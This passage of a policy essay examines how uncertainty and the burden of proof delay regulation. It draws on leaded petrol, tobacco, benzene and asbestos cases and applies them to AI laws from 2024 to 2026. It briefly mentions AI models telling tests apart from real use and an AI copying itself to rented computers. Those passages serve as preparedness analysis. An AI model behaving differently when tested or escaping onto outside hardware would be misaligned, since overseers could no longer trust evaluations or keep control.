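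The Brazilian and American results are more similar than they look. About 42% of the mayors who attended ended up using reminder letters, assuming they would otherwise have been as likely as the rest to do so, which means most still didn't. The studies also compared different things. Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who heard about the research with mayors who didn't, so some may have acted because they learned that the letters existed or because an expert recommended them. The American cities all knew about their messages and had liked them enough to test them, and that study compared the effect of strong results with the effect of weak ones.

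Who received the evidence probably also mattered. A Brazilian mayor can tell the tax office to send a letter, while the American trials usually went through department staff, who said they most needed their superiors to make the work a priority.

Inertia may have played a part in Brazil as well. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session was about ten times as persuasive for municipalities that already sent a letter and only had to improve it as for those that did not. But this estimate is imprecise, another model fits the data about as well, and nobody had asked which municipalities were sending letters before the convention.

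Both studies concern cheap and uncontroversial policies, so they can't show how officials respond to evidence about an expensive rule that a powerful industry opposes.

### Doubt made on purpose

An industry that would lose from a rule can gain from keeping a question open. The best-documented cases are leaded petrol and tobacco.

American companies began selling petrol with tetraethyl lead, which stops engines from knocking, in 1923. More than a dozen workers died making the additive. Sales stopped in May 1925, and the Surgeon General called a conference on the danger. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, concedes that the health experts there had little evidence about the risk to the public. Robert Kehoe, a doctor working for the manufacturer, Ethyl Corporation, promised that the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone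 could show that "an actual hazard exists".

A committee of medical experts then reviewed a short study of garage and filling-station workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use might be more dangerous and that the research had to continue. The Public Health Service declined to pay for more research and left it to the industry. According to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998), industry provided nearly all the money for lead research over the next 50 years, and most of it went to Kehoe.

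Much of the doubt in 1925 was therefore honest, and the industry's main achievement was to prolong it. Kehoe found lead even in people who didn't handle the additive, and he argued from this that lead was a normal part of the human body. But some of these people worked in the same plant as those who did handle it, and others were Mexican villagers who ate from dishes containing lead. In the 1960s the geochemist Clair Patterson, working in a much cleaner laboratory, concluded that modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors. Needleman reports that Patterson turned down research money from Ethyl and then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the oil industry's trade association.

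The companies also misled officials about the alternatives. In April 1925 Thomas Midgley, who ran the General Motors laboratory that developed the additive, told chemists that nothing else available would work. But in 1922 he had written that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce knocking (Kovarik 2005, *ETHYL*). Standard Oil, one of Ethyl's owners, was itself selling a benzene blend. The companies exaggerated the impact uncertainty about exhaust fumes but expressed false certainty that there was no alternative.

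Tobacco companies mostly exaggerated impact uncertainty by disputing that smoking causes disease. In 1954 they set up a research committee, which *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes as part of a plan to use science to sow doubt. According to the writer Richard Kluger, a Philip Morris scientist had told colleagues by 1961 that the company's laboratory had found 42 known carcinogens in cigarette smoke. A 1969 document from another company, Brown & Williamson, contains the line "Doubt is our product", as quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*.

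In a 1972 memo quoted in *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge* (Landman, 1999), Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, called the approach a "holding strategy". It included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and calling for more research as the only way to settle the question. He also proposed two other explanations for smokers' illnesses: that smokers differ from other people in heredity and way of life, and that pollution, viruses and stress contribute too.

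As with lead, the tobacco industry was more confident when it discussed remedies. A 1989 planning document showed that companies knew their voluntary codes didn't work and promoted them to head off binding rules, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*.

Panzer thought the strategy had worked well in court but had only allowed "an orderly retreat" in politics. Where it did delay a law, the companies used doubt as a pretext, but a legislator who believed them could have been held back by real uncertainty. Better information might have changed her vote, though it wouldn't have changed the companies' position.

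Such a campaign is harder to recognise while it is under way. Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, list 28 tactics from five well-known cases, including tobacco. The organisations in all five cases attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited reputable supporters, misrepresented data, used exaggerated language and tried to influence government. Goldberg and Vandenberg regard this combination as the strongest sign that doubt is manufactured.

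But they looked only at organisations already notorious for manufacturing doubt, so they can't say how often honest critics do the same things. Suppose 90% of dishonest critics attack study designs, and so do 60% of honest ones. Seeing a critic attack a study's design then raises the odds that the critic is dishonest by a factor of only 1.5. Misrepresenting data is a better sign of dishonesty, because honest critics should do it much less often.

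The clearest evidence that uncertainty is not the real cause is a gap between what a company says in public and what its own staff have found, but that gap often emerges only decades later. Uneven standards of proof are easier to spot. Ethyl wanted proof that exhaust was dangerous, yet the reassuring estimate of how much lead people would breathe relied on the company's own test, in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. When independent researchers measured the air in the 1960s, they found far more lead than the estimate implied.

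### Blame, authority and values

An honest official may also hesitate because she fears blame, which can make her demand more certainty than the public interest requires. Suppose the public gains 10 units if a rule works and loses 10 if it fails. The public gains on average if the rule is more likely to work than not. But the official gets 1 unit of credit if it works and 12 units of blame if it fails, so she wants to be at least 92% sure. If she puts the chance at 90%, she will ask for another study, even if no plausible result could bring her estimate below 50%.

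In that case the study has no value to the public as information, but it could protect her from blame. Sharing responsibility for the decision might speed it up more than further research would. Fear of blame probably explains little of what happened in the American cities, where the messages were harmless and each city had already approved them.

Officials may also lack the authority to act. The Surgeon General opened the 1925 conference by saying that no federal law let the Public Health Service control interstate shipments of tetraethyl lead, even if it turned out to be harmful. Proof of harm might have persuaded Congress to pass such a law, but he couldn't have imposed a ban himself. Kovarik notes that New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey had already banned sales, although they knew no more about the long-term effects of exhaust than the Surgeon General did. They were also under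 more pressure, because workers had just died at a New Jersey refinery across the river from New York.

When several governments could act, each can wait for the others or argue about who should go first, as in the dispute over whether Congress should override state AI laws.

People at the 1925 conference also disagreed about values. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, said there that industry's engineers thought a little poisoning shouldn't stand in the way of a great industrial advance, while the health experts put people's health first. Kehoe's promise to follow the facts made the dispute sound purely factual, but it was also about whether cheaper motoring was worth some poisoning.

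### How to tell a cause from a pretext

If an official objects to a bill because of uncertainty, her response once someone answers the objection is evidence of whether it was her real reason. She may support the bill, or she may immediately raise a new objection. An industry paper against a stronger cigarette warning, in the collection of the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society (2025), denied that any laboratory or clinical evidence linked smoking to disease. It then argued that the existing warning had done its job because over 90% of smokers knew about it. Proof that smoking causes disease would not have answered the second argument.

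A new objection can still be honest. As the worked example of the three studies showed, learning that a dangerous capability exists can make it worth asking whether a policy works. So it helps to ask for all the objections at the start. If a legislator names both capability and cost in January, she isn't changing her demands when she raises cost in June. An objection that never changes can be suspicious too. In 1975, after half a century of research, an author Nriagu quotes still maintained that the search for evidence against leaded petrol had "produced nothing of substance".

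It also helps to ask what evidence would be enough. Kehoe seemed to answer this when he promised to stop if someone showed a hazard, but he didn't say how much lead in people's blood would count as a hazard or who would decide. A legislator could answer that she will back a testing rule if two independent teams get a model to break into a practice network. Someone without the expertise to set such a test can instead name a person or institution whose judgement she would accept. If she won't do that either, more research is unlikely to change her mind.

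Finally, people who need an answer should be willing to give something up for it, as the Brazilian officials gave up their lottery tickets. The Public Health Service declined to fund the research its own committee had asked for, which suggested that finding the answer was not a priority. A developer that says nobody knows what its model can do could let outsiders test it.

But tobacco companies spent heavily on research too. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examines how the companies' lawyers helped choose which projects to fund. General Motors arranged for the US Bureau of Mines to study leaded exhaust under a contract that let the company control the results and when they were released. Paying for research is better evidence of sincerity if the funder can't influence the findings or withhold them.

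Even sincere interest may not lead to action. The American cities paid for the staff time and materials their trials needed, then dropped nearly all the new messages that had worked. To judge whether an answer will make a difference, an observer should also check whether anyone has the job and the budget to act on it.

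## How the burden of proof decides which uncertainty blocks

An official with the staff, the budget and a sincere interest in the answer may still be unable to act because she has to meet the burden of proof. This rule determines who must show what before a decision can go ahead, and what happens if nobody can. Because it requires someone to establish a particular fact, uncertainty about that fact can stop a decision, while equally deep uncertainty about something else has no legal effect. US regulators of dangerous substances have faced this problem repeatedly.

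### Benzene and the size of the risk

By the mid-1970s, studies had shown that workers who breathed a lot of benzene, a chemical in petrol and solvents, were more likely to get leukaemia. The legal limit in American workplaces was 10 parts per million. Nobody knew whether that was low enough, because the evidence came mostly from people who had breathed far more.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) presumed that no amount of a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as industry could manage. When it proposed to cut the benzene limit from 10 parts per million to 1, it asked the public whether 1 was the lowest feasible level, but not whether 10 was dangerous.

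In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Four of the nine justices concluded that OSHA first had to find that the old limit left workers facing a significant risk, and a fifth voted against the new limit on other grounds. Three of the four added that OSHA had to show that such a risk was "at least more likely than not".

Given the same uncertain evidence about low doses, OSHA's policy led to the strictest feasible limit, while the justices' rule left the limit at 10 parts per million. Impact uncertainty blocked the decision only because the regulator bore the burden of resolving it.

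The justices let OSHA act without certainty. It could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and it didn't have to wait for deaths. As examples, the justices called a one-in-a-billion chance of dying clearly insignificant and said that a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. The risk from benzene may have been close to one in a thousand. According to industry testimony, the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that would be at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000.

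A more-likely-than-not test can reject a risk that is large on average. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the old limit kills one worker in 100 and a 60% chance that it kills nobody. The average is four deaths per 1,000 workers, well above the justices' example of a significant risk. But the limit more likely than not kills nobody, so a regulator who applied the test literally would keep it.

OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt, and this time it included numerical estimates of the risk.

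Under the benzene test, OSHA also found too little evidence of a significant risk in cottonseed mills to justify lower dust limits. Yet the medical experts unanimously recommended monitoring the workers' health, partly to find out how large the risk was, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The justices in the benzene case had said that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below its legal limit. A regulator can therefore face a lighter burden of proof for gathering evidence than for restricting a substance.

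In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's cotton dust standard without requiring the agency to weigh costs against benefits. A regulator of asbestos had more difficulty under a different law.

### Asbestos and the milder alternatives

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had much less doubt about asbestos than OSHA had about benzene. It spent ten years on the question, reviewed more than 100 studies and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives as economists discount future money, and to cost $450–800 million.

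The Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on chemicals, required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" rules that would give adequate protection. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The judges reasoned that a ban is the most burdensome option, so the EPA had to show that milder ones, such as warning labels or controls on use, wouldn't give adequate protection. But the EPA had compared only two situations: no further regulation under the Act and no asbestos manufacture at all.

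This was response uncertainty. The judges accepted that asbestos is toxic, but they wanted to know what each alternative would achieve and cost. They also objected that the EPA hadn't assessed the dangers of substitutes, some of which were known carcinogens. They pointed to asbestos pipe, where the ban would save about three lives at $43–76 million each. The figure was that high partly because the EPA had counted only the lives saved over 13 years, although asbestos can kill people decades after they breathe it.

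A burden like this grows with the number of alternatives. Suppose the EPA is 90% sure that each of six milder options would be inadequate. If these judgements are independent, it can be only 53% sure that all six would be inadequate. They probably aren't independent, since whatever makes labels fail may make other mild measures fail too. But every extra option still gives opponents another chance to find a gap in the agency's case.

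OSHA regulated asbestos under a second law with a different burden of proof. While the EPA was preparing its ban, OSHA was already lowering the amount allowed in workplace air, and it didn't have to prove that nothing milder would work. After the ruling, the EPA kept little more than its power to ban products that companies no longer made, an issue the court revisited in a later order published by the Environmental Law Reporter (1992). The EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the old law, which people came to regard as having no force in practice, according to Rothschild (2024).

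### Chemicals that nobody had tested

The same law made it hard to find out which chemicals were dangerous. Before the EPA could order a company to test a chemical, it had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made so much of it that many people or much of the environment would be exposed. It also had to show that existing data were inadequate. Unless exposure was large-scale, the EPA therefore needed signs that a chemical was dangerous before it could order testing.

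Uncertainty about what a substance can do blocked the EPA here, and this is the closest equivalent of capability uncertainty in AI. The rule also gave companies a reason not to test their products, because a company that found a problem would give the EPA the evidence it needed to regulate the product. Rothschild notes that the vast majority of chemicals in use have never been tested for safety.

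Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The EPA can now order tests it needs for a risk evaluation without first finding signs of risk. It decides whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, then considers cost when it chooses a remedy. Congress also deleted the "least burdensome" requirement and set deadlines for evaluating chemicals and restricting the dangerous ones. A company could previously start producing a new chemical if the EPA did nothing for 90 days, but now it has to wait for the EPA to make a finding about the risk.

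In March 2024 the EPA used the new powers to ban chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies still imported into the United States. Opponents challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit. The EPA told the court in June 2025 that it would reconsider the ban, but dropped that plan in July and left the rule in place. The change in the law probably made the ban easier, but so did the fact that far fewer products depended on asbestos than in 1989.

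| Decision | What the regulator had to show | Uncertainty that blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the benzene limit (1980 ruling) | The old limit left a significant risk | Impact |
| Ban asbestos (1991 ruling) | Nothing less burdensome would be enough | Response |
| Order tests of a chemical (before 2016) | Signs of risk, or large-scale exposure | What the chemical can do |

### How long workplace rules took

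The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the 58 significant standards that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010, after the benzene ruling. Its report, *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), found that they took an average of 7 years and 9 months, with a range of 15 months to about 19 years. The average for the 1990s was almost ten years. These figures leave out unfinished standards, such as the one on silica dust, which OSHA had been working on since 1997.

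Experts and officials told GAO that the main causes of delay were a growing number of required procedures, shifting priorities and strict review by the courts. Strict review concerns proof, as do the procedures that require OSHA to produce more analysis. But a change of priorities can stall a standard no matter how good the evidence is. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that GAO director Revae Moran told senators GAO couldn't tell why OSHA took so long in some cases.

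Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards. These took 4 years and 7 months on average, which means the other 49 averaged about 8 years and 4 months. Under a deadline, the agency can't simply keep studying when the proof is incomplete. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of deadlines, because Congress exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures and may set deadlines mainly where it has already made up its mind.

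OSHA can also issue emergency standards, but only if it finds that workers face a "grave danger" and that an emergency standard is necessary. It therefore has to prove more than it would for an ordinary standard, and in less time. GAO found that OSHA had issued no emergency standards since 1983 because it struggled to assemble the evidence.

### The evidence dilemma in AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for AI. More than 100 experts contributed to this review of the science, and about 30 governments and international bodies helped guide it. The report uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the position policymakers face when AI capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench rules that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people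 exposed to serious dangers.

Acting early is risky mainly because of response uncertainty, while waiting is risky because of uncertainty about capabilities and impact. More research into the dangers of AI would therefore help with only the second risk.

When no one knows whether a model is dangerous, the burden of proof determines whether developers can release it. They can if release is allowed unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, but they can't if they must first show that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues recommend neither rule because their review doesn't make policy recommendations, but other researchers have argued about how strong the evidence should be.

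### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They wanted scientific understanding to inform AI policy, and a "high evidentiary standard" for the risks behind any "highly committal policy". The case for this position runs roughly as follows:

1. A costly rule that is hard to reverse does harm if the danger is imaginary or the rule doesn't work.
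2. For some of the gravest risks, such as AI-assisted biological attacks, evidence is incomplete and experts disagree widely.
3. A rule aimed at AI is justified by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing tools such as search engines.
4. So the more a policy commits a government, the stronger the evidence of marginal risk should be.
5. Where the evidence is weak, governments should help to produce more of it.

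The first premise, the irreversibility argument for waiting, is sound but limited. The third is harder to establish than it looks because it requires evidence about impact as well as capability. The evidence has to show that a model gives correct answers about a pathogen and that it makes an attack easier than it would be with a search engine and a library.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard favours inaction. Their argument has its own premises:

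1. The existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and a harm without precedent leaves no record.
2. Companies have reasons not to produce evidence against themselves.
3. Some rules restrict what developers may do, while others only require them to register models, report incidents or document risks.
4. Rules of the second sort cost little and produce evidence.
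5. So a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone restrictions, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules now.

The space shuttle *Challenger* illustrates the danger of relying on past experience. It flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each launch would still complete nine in a row 39% of the time, so *Challenger*'s record did not rule out a level of risk that nobody would have accepted.

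To support the second premise, Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about documents where an engineer reports a possible design flaw, because an opposing lawyer could use them in court. This risk gives companies the same incentive to avoid producing evidence of harm that the old chemicals law did, and a duty to document risks removes some of that incentive.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues asked for strong evidence only for highly committal policies, and Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone restrictions. By 2025, supporters of evidence-based policy were also recommending tests before release, more disclosure by developers, monitoring of harms, and legal protection for outside researchers. Most of these overlap with the 15 evidence-seeking measures that Casper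 and colleagues propose. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had adopted 14 of the 15 at least in part, and the UK only one, a national AI institute.

They also object that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that the 2024 article didn't list. The article now says that several of them have unlisted affiliations, but it doesn't name the affiliations. Given how tobacco companies used calls for more research, these ties are a reason to examine the argument more closely, but they don't show that any premise is false.

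The remaining dispute is mostly over the fourth premise of the reply. Casper and colleagues see the downside of a registration rule as some unnecessary paperwork, which they consider practically negligible. That is plausible for registration, but less so for a mandatory outside assessment that could delay a release.

The value of a reporting rule also depends on the decisions it might change. In the worked example, learning whether models had the dangerous capability was worth 2 when the policy cost 12, so a reporting rule that revealed this at a cost of 1 would be worth adopting even though the policy wasn't yet justified. When the policy cost 20, the reporting rule would make sense only alongside evidence about impact or response. Casper and colleagues have a strong case for collecting evidence, but rules that reveal only what models can do may leave legislators waiting for evidence about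 impact or response.

### Preparing without a forecast

Some measures need less proof because they are useful even if AI turns out to be fairly harmless. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should therefore concentrate on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong. Securing software, for example, protects against human hackers as well as AI. They prefer this approach to keeping powerful models in a few hands, which they think would create single points of failure.

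The earlier policy cost 12, averted a loss of 80, and needed at least a 15% chance that the danger was real and the policy worked. If it also prevents 8 of harm from ordinary causes, the expected benefit from averting the AI danger has to cover only the remaining 4. The required probability then falls to 5%, so two legislators who disagree about AI could both vote for the policy.

But resilience doesn't remove response uncertainty. Somebody still has to find out which defences work and get organisations to adopt them. The American cities that dropped their successful letters show that adoption can fail even when a measure is cheap. Resilience also helps less with a disaster that nobody can recover from.

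Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, apply similar reasoning to governments and object to planning that ranks dangers by likelihood. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms. The UK's national security assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or judged less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. This kind of planning also sets a burden of proof, since a danger has to seem likely enough before governments prepare for it.

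Mengesha and colleagues instead ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, such as detecting an AI system that has copied itself to rented computers, or ordering its shutdown. They collected 28 scenarios about biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and concentration of power. They varied these by combining features such as whether someone intends the harm and whether the AI acts without human approval. They also listed 65 response capacities. For each scenario, raters judge whether a capacity would help, whether the government could deploy it in time without preparation, whether anything could replace it, and what side effects it would have.

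A government can then pick a decision rule, such as choosing the capacities that help in the most scenarios without serious side effects. In the pilot, the capacities to get institutions to respond and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every rule. The loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capacities the team rated, so a government that lacked just one of those required might fail.

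These results are very preliminary. The team did the ratings itself and covered only 13 of the 65 capacities, each at most twice. The method also still involves some judgements about likelihood. Because every scenario gets equal weight, a planner who adds five cyberattacks makes defences against cyberattacks look more important, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. Their approach mainly helps a government decide what to have ready, and doesn't specify when to spend the money or use the powers.

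### Rules that take effect when the evidence arrives

An if-then commitment addresses when to act. A developer or government decides in advance that if a model reaches a certain capability, specified safeguards will follow. People can agree on this without agreeing on when the capability will arrive, or whether it ever will. They must also say beforehand what evidence would be enough to trigger the safeguards, which Kehoe never did for leaded petrol.

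A rule that requires safeguards if a model has a dangerous capability also needs a burden of proof. The safeguards can apply only once someone shows that the model has the capability, or they can apply unless someone rules it out. Anthropic took the second approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had. These included filters to block dangerous answers about weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic's policy called for them once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for previous models.

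Bengio and colleagues report that several other developers added safeguards that year because tests before release couldn't rule out that their models would help novices develop weapons. If these companies had required proof of the danger first, they could have released the models without the safeguards, given the same test results.

Ruling out a dangerous capability takes a lot of testing. If a model fails a dangerous task 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. Even then, the result applies only to the tasks and tools in the test. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a reassuring result less convincing. Such doubts lead to more safeguards under a "cannot rule out" rule, but to fewer under a rule that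 requires proof of danger.

The burden of proof also determines who wants better tests. If a developer has to pay for safeguards until it can rule out a danger, it gains from a test that could settle the question. If regulators have to prove the danger first, the developer gains from leaving the question open, as chemical companies did before 2016.

The drawback is that some harmless models will get safeguards they don't need. Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost. A safeguard that costs 2 and averts a loss of 80 if the danger is real is worth having once the probability of danger exceeds 2.5%, so it makes sense to require it unless tests show that the probability is lower. If halting development costs 40 and averts the same loss, the probability has to exceed 50%, which is close to the test in the benzene case. The standard of proof therefore rises with the cost of the measure,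 and cheap precautions can be required on less evidence than drastic ones. This gives both sides in the dispute over evidence-based policy most of what they want.

Voluntary commitments are also weak because the company that makes them can change them. Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. Mengesha and colleagues say that under the new version, any slowdown in development depends on rivals taking measures that Anthropic can verify. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had already allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. These clauses are understandable, since a company that stops alone may lose its lead without making the world much safer. But they add a second fact that someone must establish, so even if tests proved that an Anthropic model was dangerous, uncertainty about its rivals' actions could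 still prevent a slowdown.

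## What held up AI decisions from 2024 to 2026

Courts that ruled on benzene and asbestos stated which missing fact stopped the regulator. The record of an AI decision is usually thinner, such as a governor's letter or a few remarks to reporters. For each decision, it helps to ask what officials had to decide, why they said they were delaying, which kind of uncertainty that reason refers to, and whether any evidence points to another cause. Governments that went ahead are a useful comparison because they often knew little more than those that waited.

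### California's veto of SB 1047

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom had to sign or veto Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for the ability to cause critical harm and to put safeguards in place. The bill applied to models that took at least $100 million and more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares state AI bills with other frameworks. It would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

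Newsom vetoed the bill, but he accepted much of the case for it. Newsom (2024) wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, so he didn't rely on impact uncertainty. He objected that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. He wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and pointed to studies that federal and state agencies had already started.

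These reasons combine capability uncertainty and response uncertainty. The capability uncertainty is about which small models will be dangerous, as in the earlier example of a testing rule that exempts a model wrongly believed to be harmless. An analysis of AI's trajectory would reduce this uncertainty. The response uncertainty is about whether the bill would burden harmless uses too heavily.

The argument about small models is weaker than it looks. If large models account for 70% of the danger and the bill would halve that, the total falls by 35%. False security would have to more than double the danger from small models to cancel out that reduction. Any danger from small models is a reason to add them to the bill and doesn't by itself justify exempting large ones. The complaint about harmless uses is stronger because it concerns a real drawback of the bill.

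The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, thought the governor's reasons for the veto contradicted each other. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he summarised the message as "the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Both objections can be true, since a badly drawn line can include harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Wiener also said he would have welcomed the governor's suggestions while there was still time to change the bill.

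There are signs that industry influence also contributed to the veto. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill because they feared it would hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on the tech industry's influence. Newsom noted near the start of his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then sought advice from a group led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs an AI startup and had vocally opposed the bill, as Fortune (2024) reported. But he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, so he wasn't simply refusing to regulate the industry.

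### The law Newsom signed a year later

Newsom's later decision to sign Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener, is better evidence than any of this. The expert report he commissioned came out in June 2025, and he signed the bill in September. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

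SB 53 kept the feature Newsom had criticised most. It covers only models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and only if the developer's annual revenue is at least $500 million, so a small company with a dangerous small model is still exempt. CSIS notes that an earlier version would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers posed a substantial danger, which might have answered Newsom's objection. Legislators dropped that provision, and he signed the bill anyway.

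Uncertainty about small models therefore probably didn't block SB 1047 on its own. The two bills differ most clearly in how much they required. The comparison below also includes the two other state laws on frontier models, from New York and Illinois.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act, New York (signed 2025) | SB 315, Illinois (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers, computing providers, auditors | Developers | Developers | Developers, outside evaluators |
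| Full shutdown | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside evaluation | Required | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Usual time limit for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |

Newsom's objection could still have been sincere. A badly placed threshold does less damage when the duties are light, so he may have found it unacceptable in 2024 and tolerable in 2025. He also had more evidence by then. Because the evidence and the bill changed at the same time, nobody can tell from this case alone which one changed his decision.

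But what happened to outside evaluation suggests that evidence mattered less than cost. Newsom's experts proposed having independent specialists test models. Legislators added such a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, a month after the experts' report, and then removed it. CSIS also describes the report as mostly about policy tools such as transparency and whistleblower protection. The report helps with response uncertainty, but it isn't the capabilities forecast Newsom had asked for.

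### Whether lighter duties need less certainty

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. The first version required outside evaluation, but legislators dropped that requirement after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. They also dropped whistleblower protections.

CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones, which largely require what companies already do, became law. One explanation, based on Casper and colleagues' argument for evidence-seeking rules, is that legislators who are unsure about capabilities or impact can still support a duty to disclose. The other is that companies fight harder against more demanding rules.

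Outside evaluation helps separate these explanations. Like disclosure, it doesn't require anyone to show in advance that a model is dangerous, and it should produce better evidence because the developer isn't examining itself. If legislators had mainly lacked evidence, they should have wanted to keep outside evaluation. Legislators in California and New York dropped it while industry was opposing it, so industry opposition explains the result better than a lack of evidence does.

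The first explanation could still be partly right. An evaluation costs more than publishing a document, so it takes stronger evidence of danger to justify one. Legislators and companies could be reacting to the same cost. In that case, disclosure laws would have passed because they needed less certainty, but they would have needed less only because disclosure was cheap.

Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, under which large developers will need annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says legislators passed the bill shortly before early June 2026, so they voted after Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. News about capabilities may have made audits easier to accept. But Michigan's bill also requires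 outside evaluation, and CSIS didn't think it was close to passing. The delay until 2028 also makes the Illinois requirement cheaper for now.

These laws still leave some response uncertainty about whom they cover. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. CSIS infers that the California and New York laws would cover just those two companies. Anthropic's Mythos wasn't on the list, presumably because outsiders couldn't estimate how much computing power went into it. Developers know their own figures, so the laws probably cover more companies than those two.

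### Laws that passed and then had to wait

Colorado and the European Union adopted broad AI laws in 2024. They later had to decide whether the laws' main duties should start on time.

Colorado's law requires companies that use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with reservations. In an attached letter, he worried about its effect on innovation, objected that it judged companies by results regardless of their intentions, and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. An attempt to revise it failed in May 2025. Legislators first postponed the law that August, to the end of June 2026, in a special session called mainly to deal with the state budget.

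The worry about innovation is response uncertainty, because nobody knew what compliance would cost. The objection about intentions is closer to a value disagreement, as was much of the argument in the special session over how to divide liability between companies that develop AI and companies that use it. The postponement gave negotiators more time, but they couldn't learn much about costs during it because nobody has to comply with a law that isn't in force. It also delayed the best evidence about how the law would work.

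The EU's AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring, education and medical devices. These duties were supposed to start in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It came into force in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

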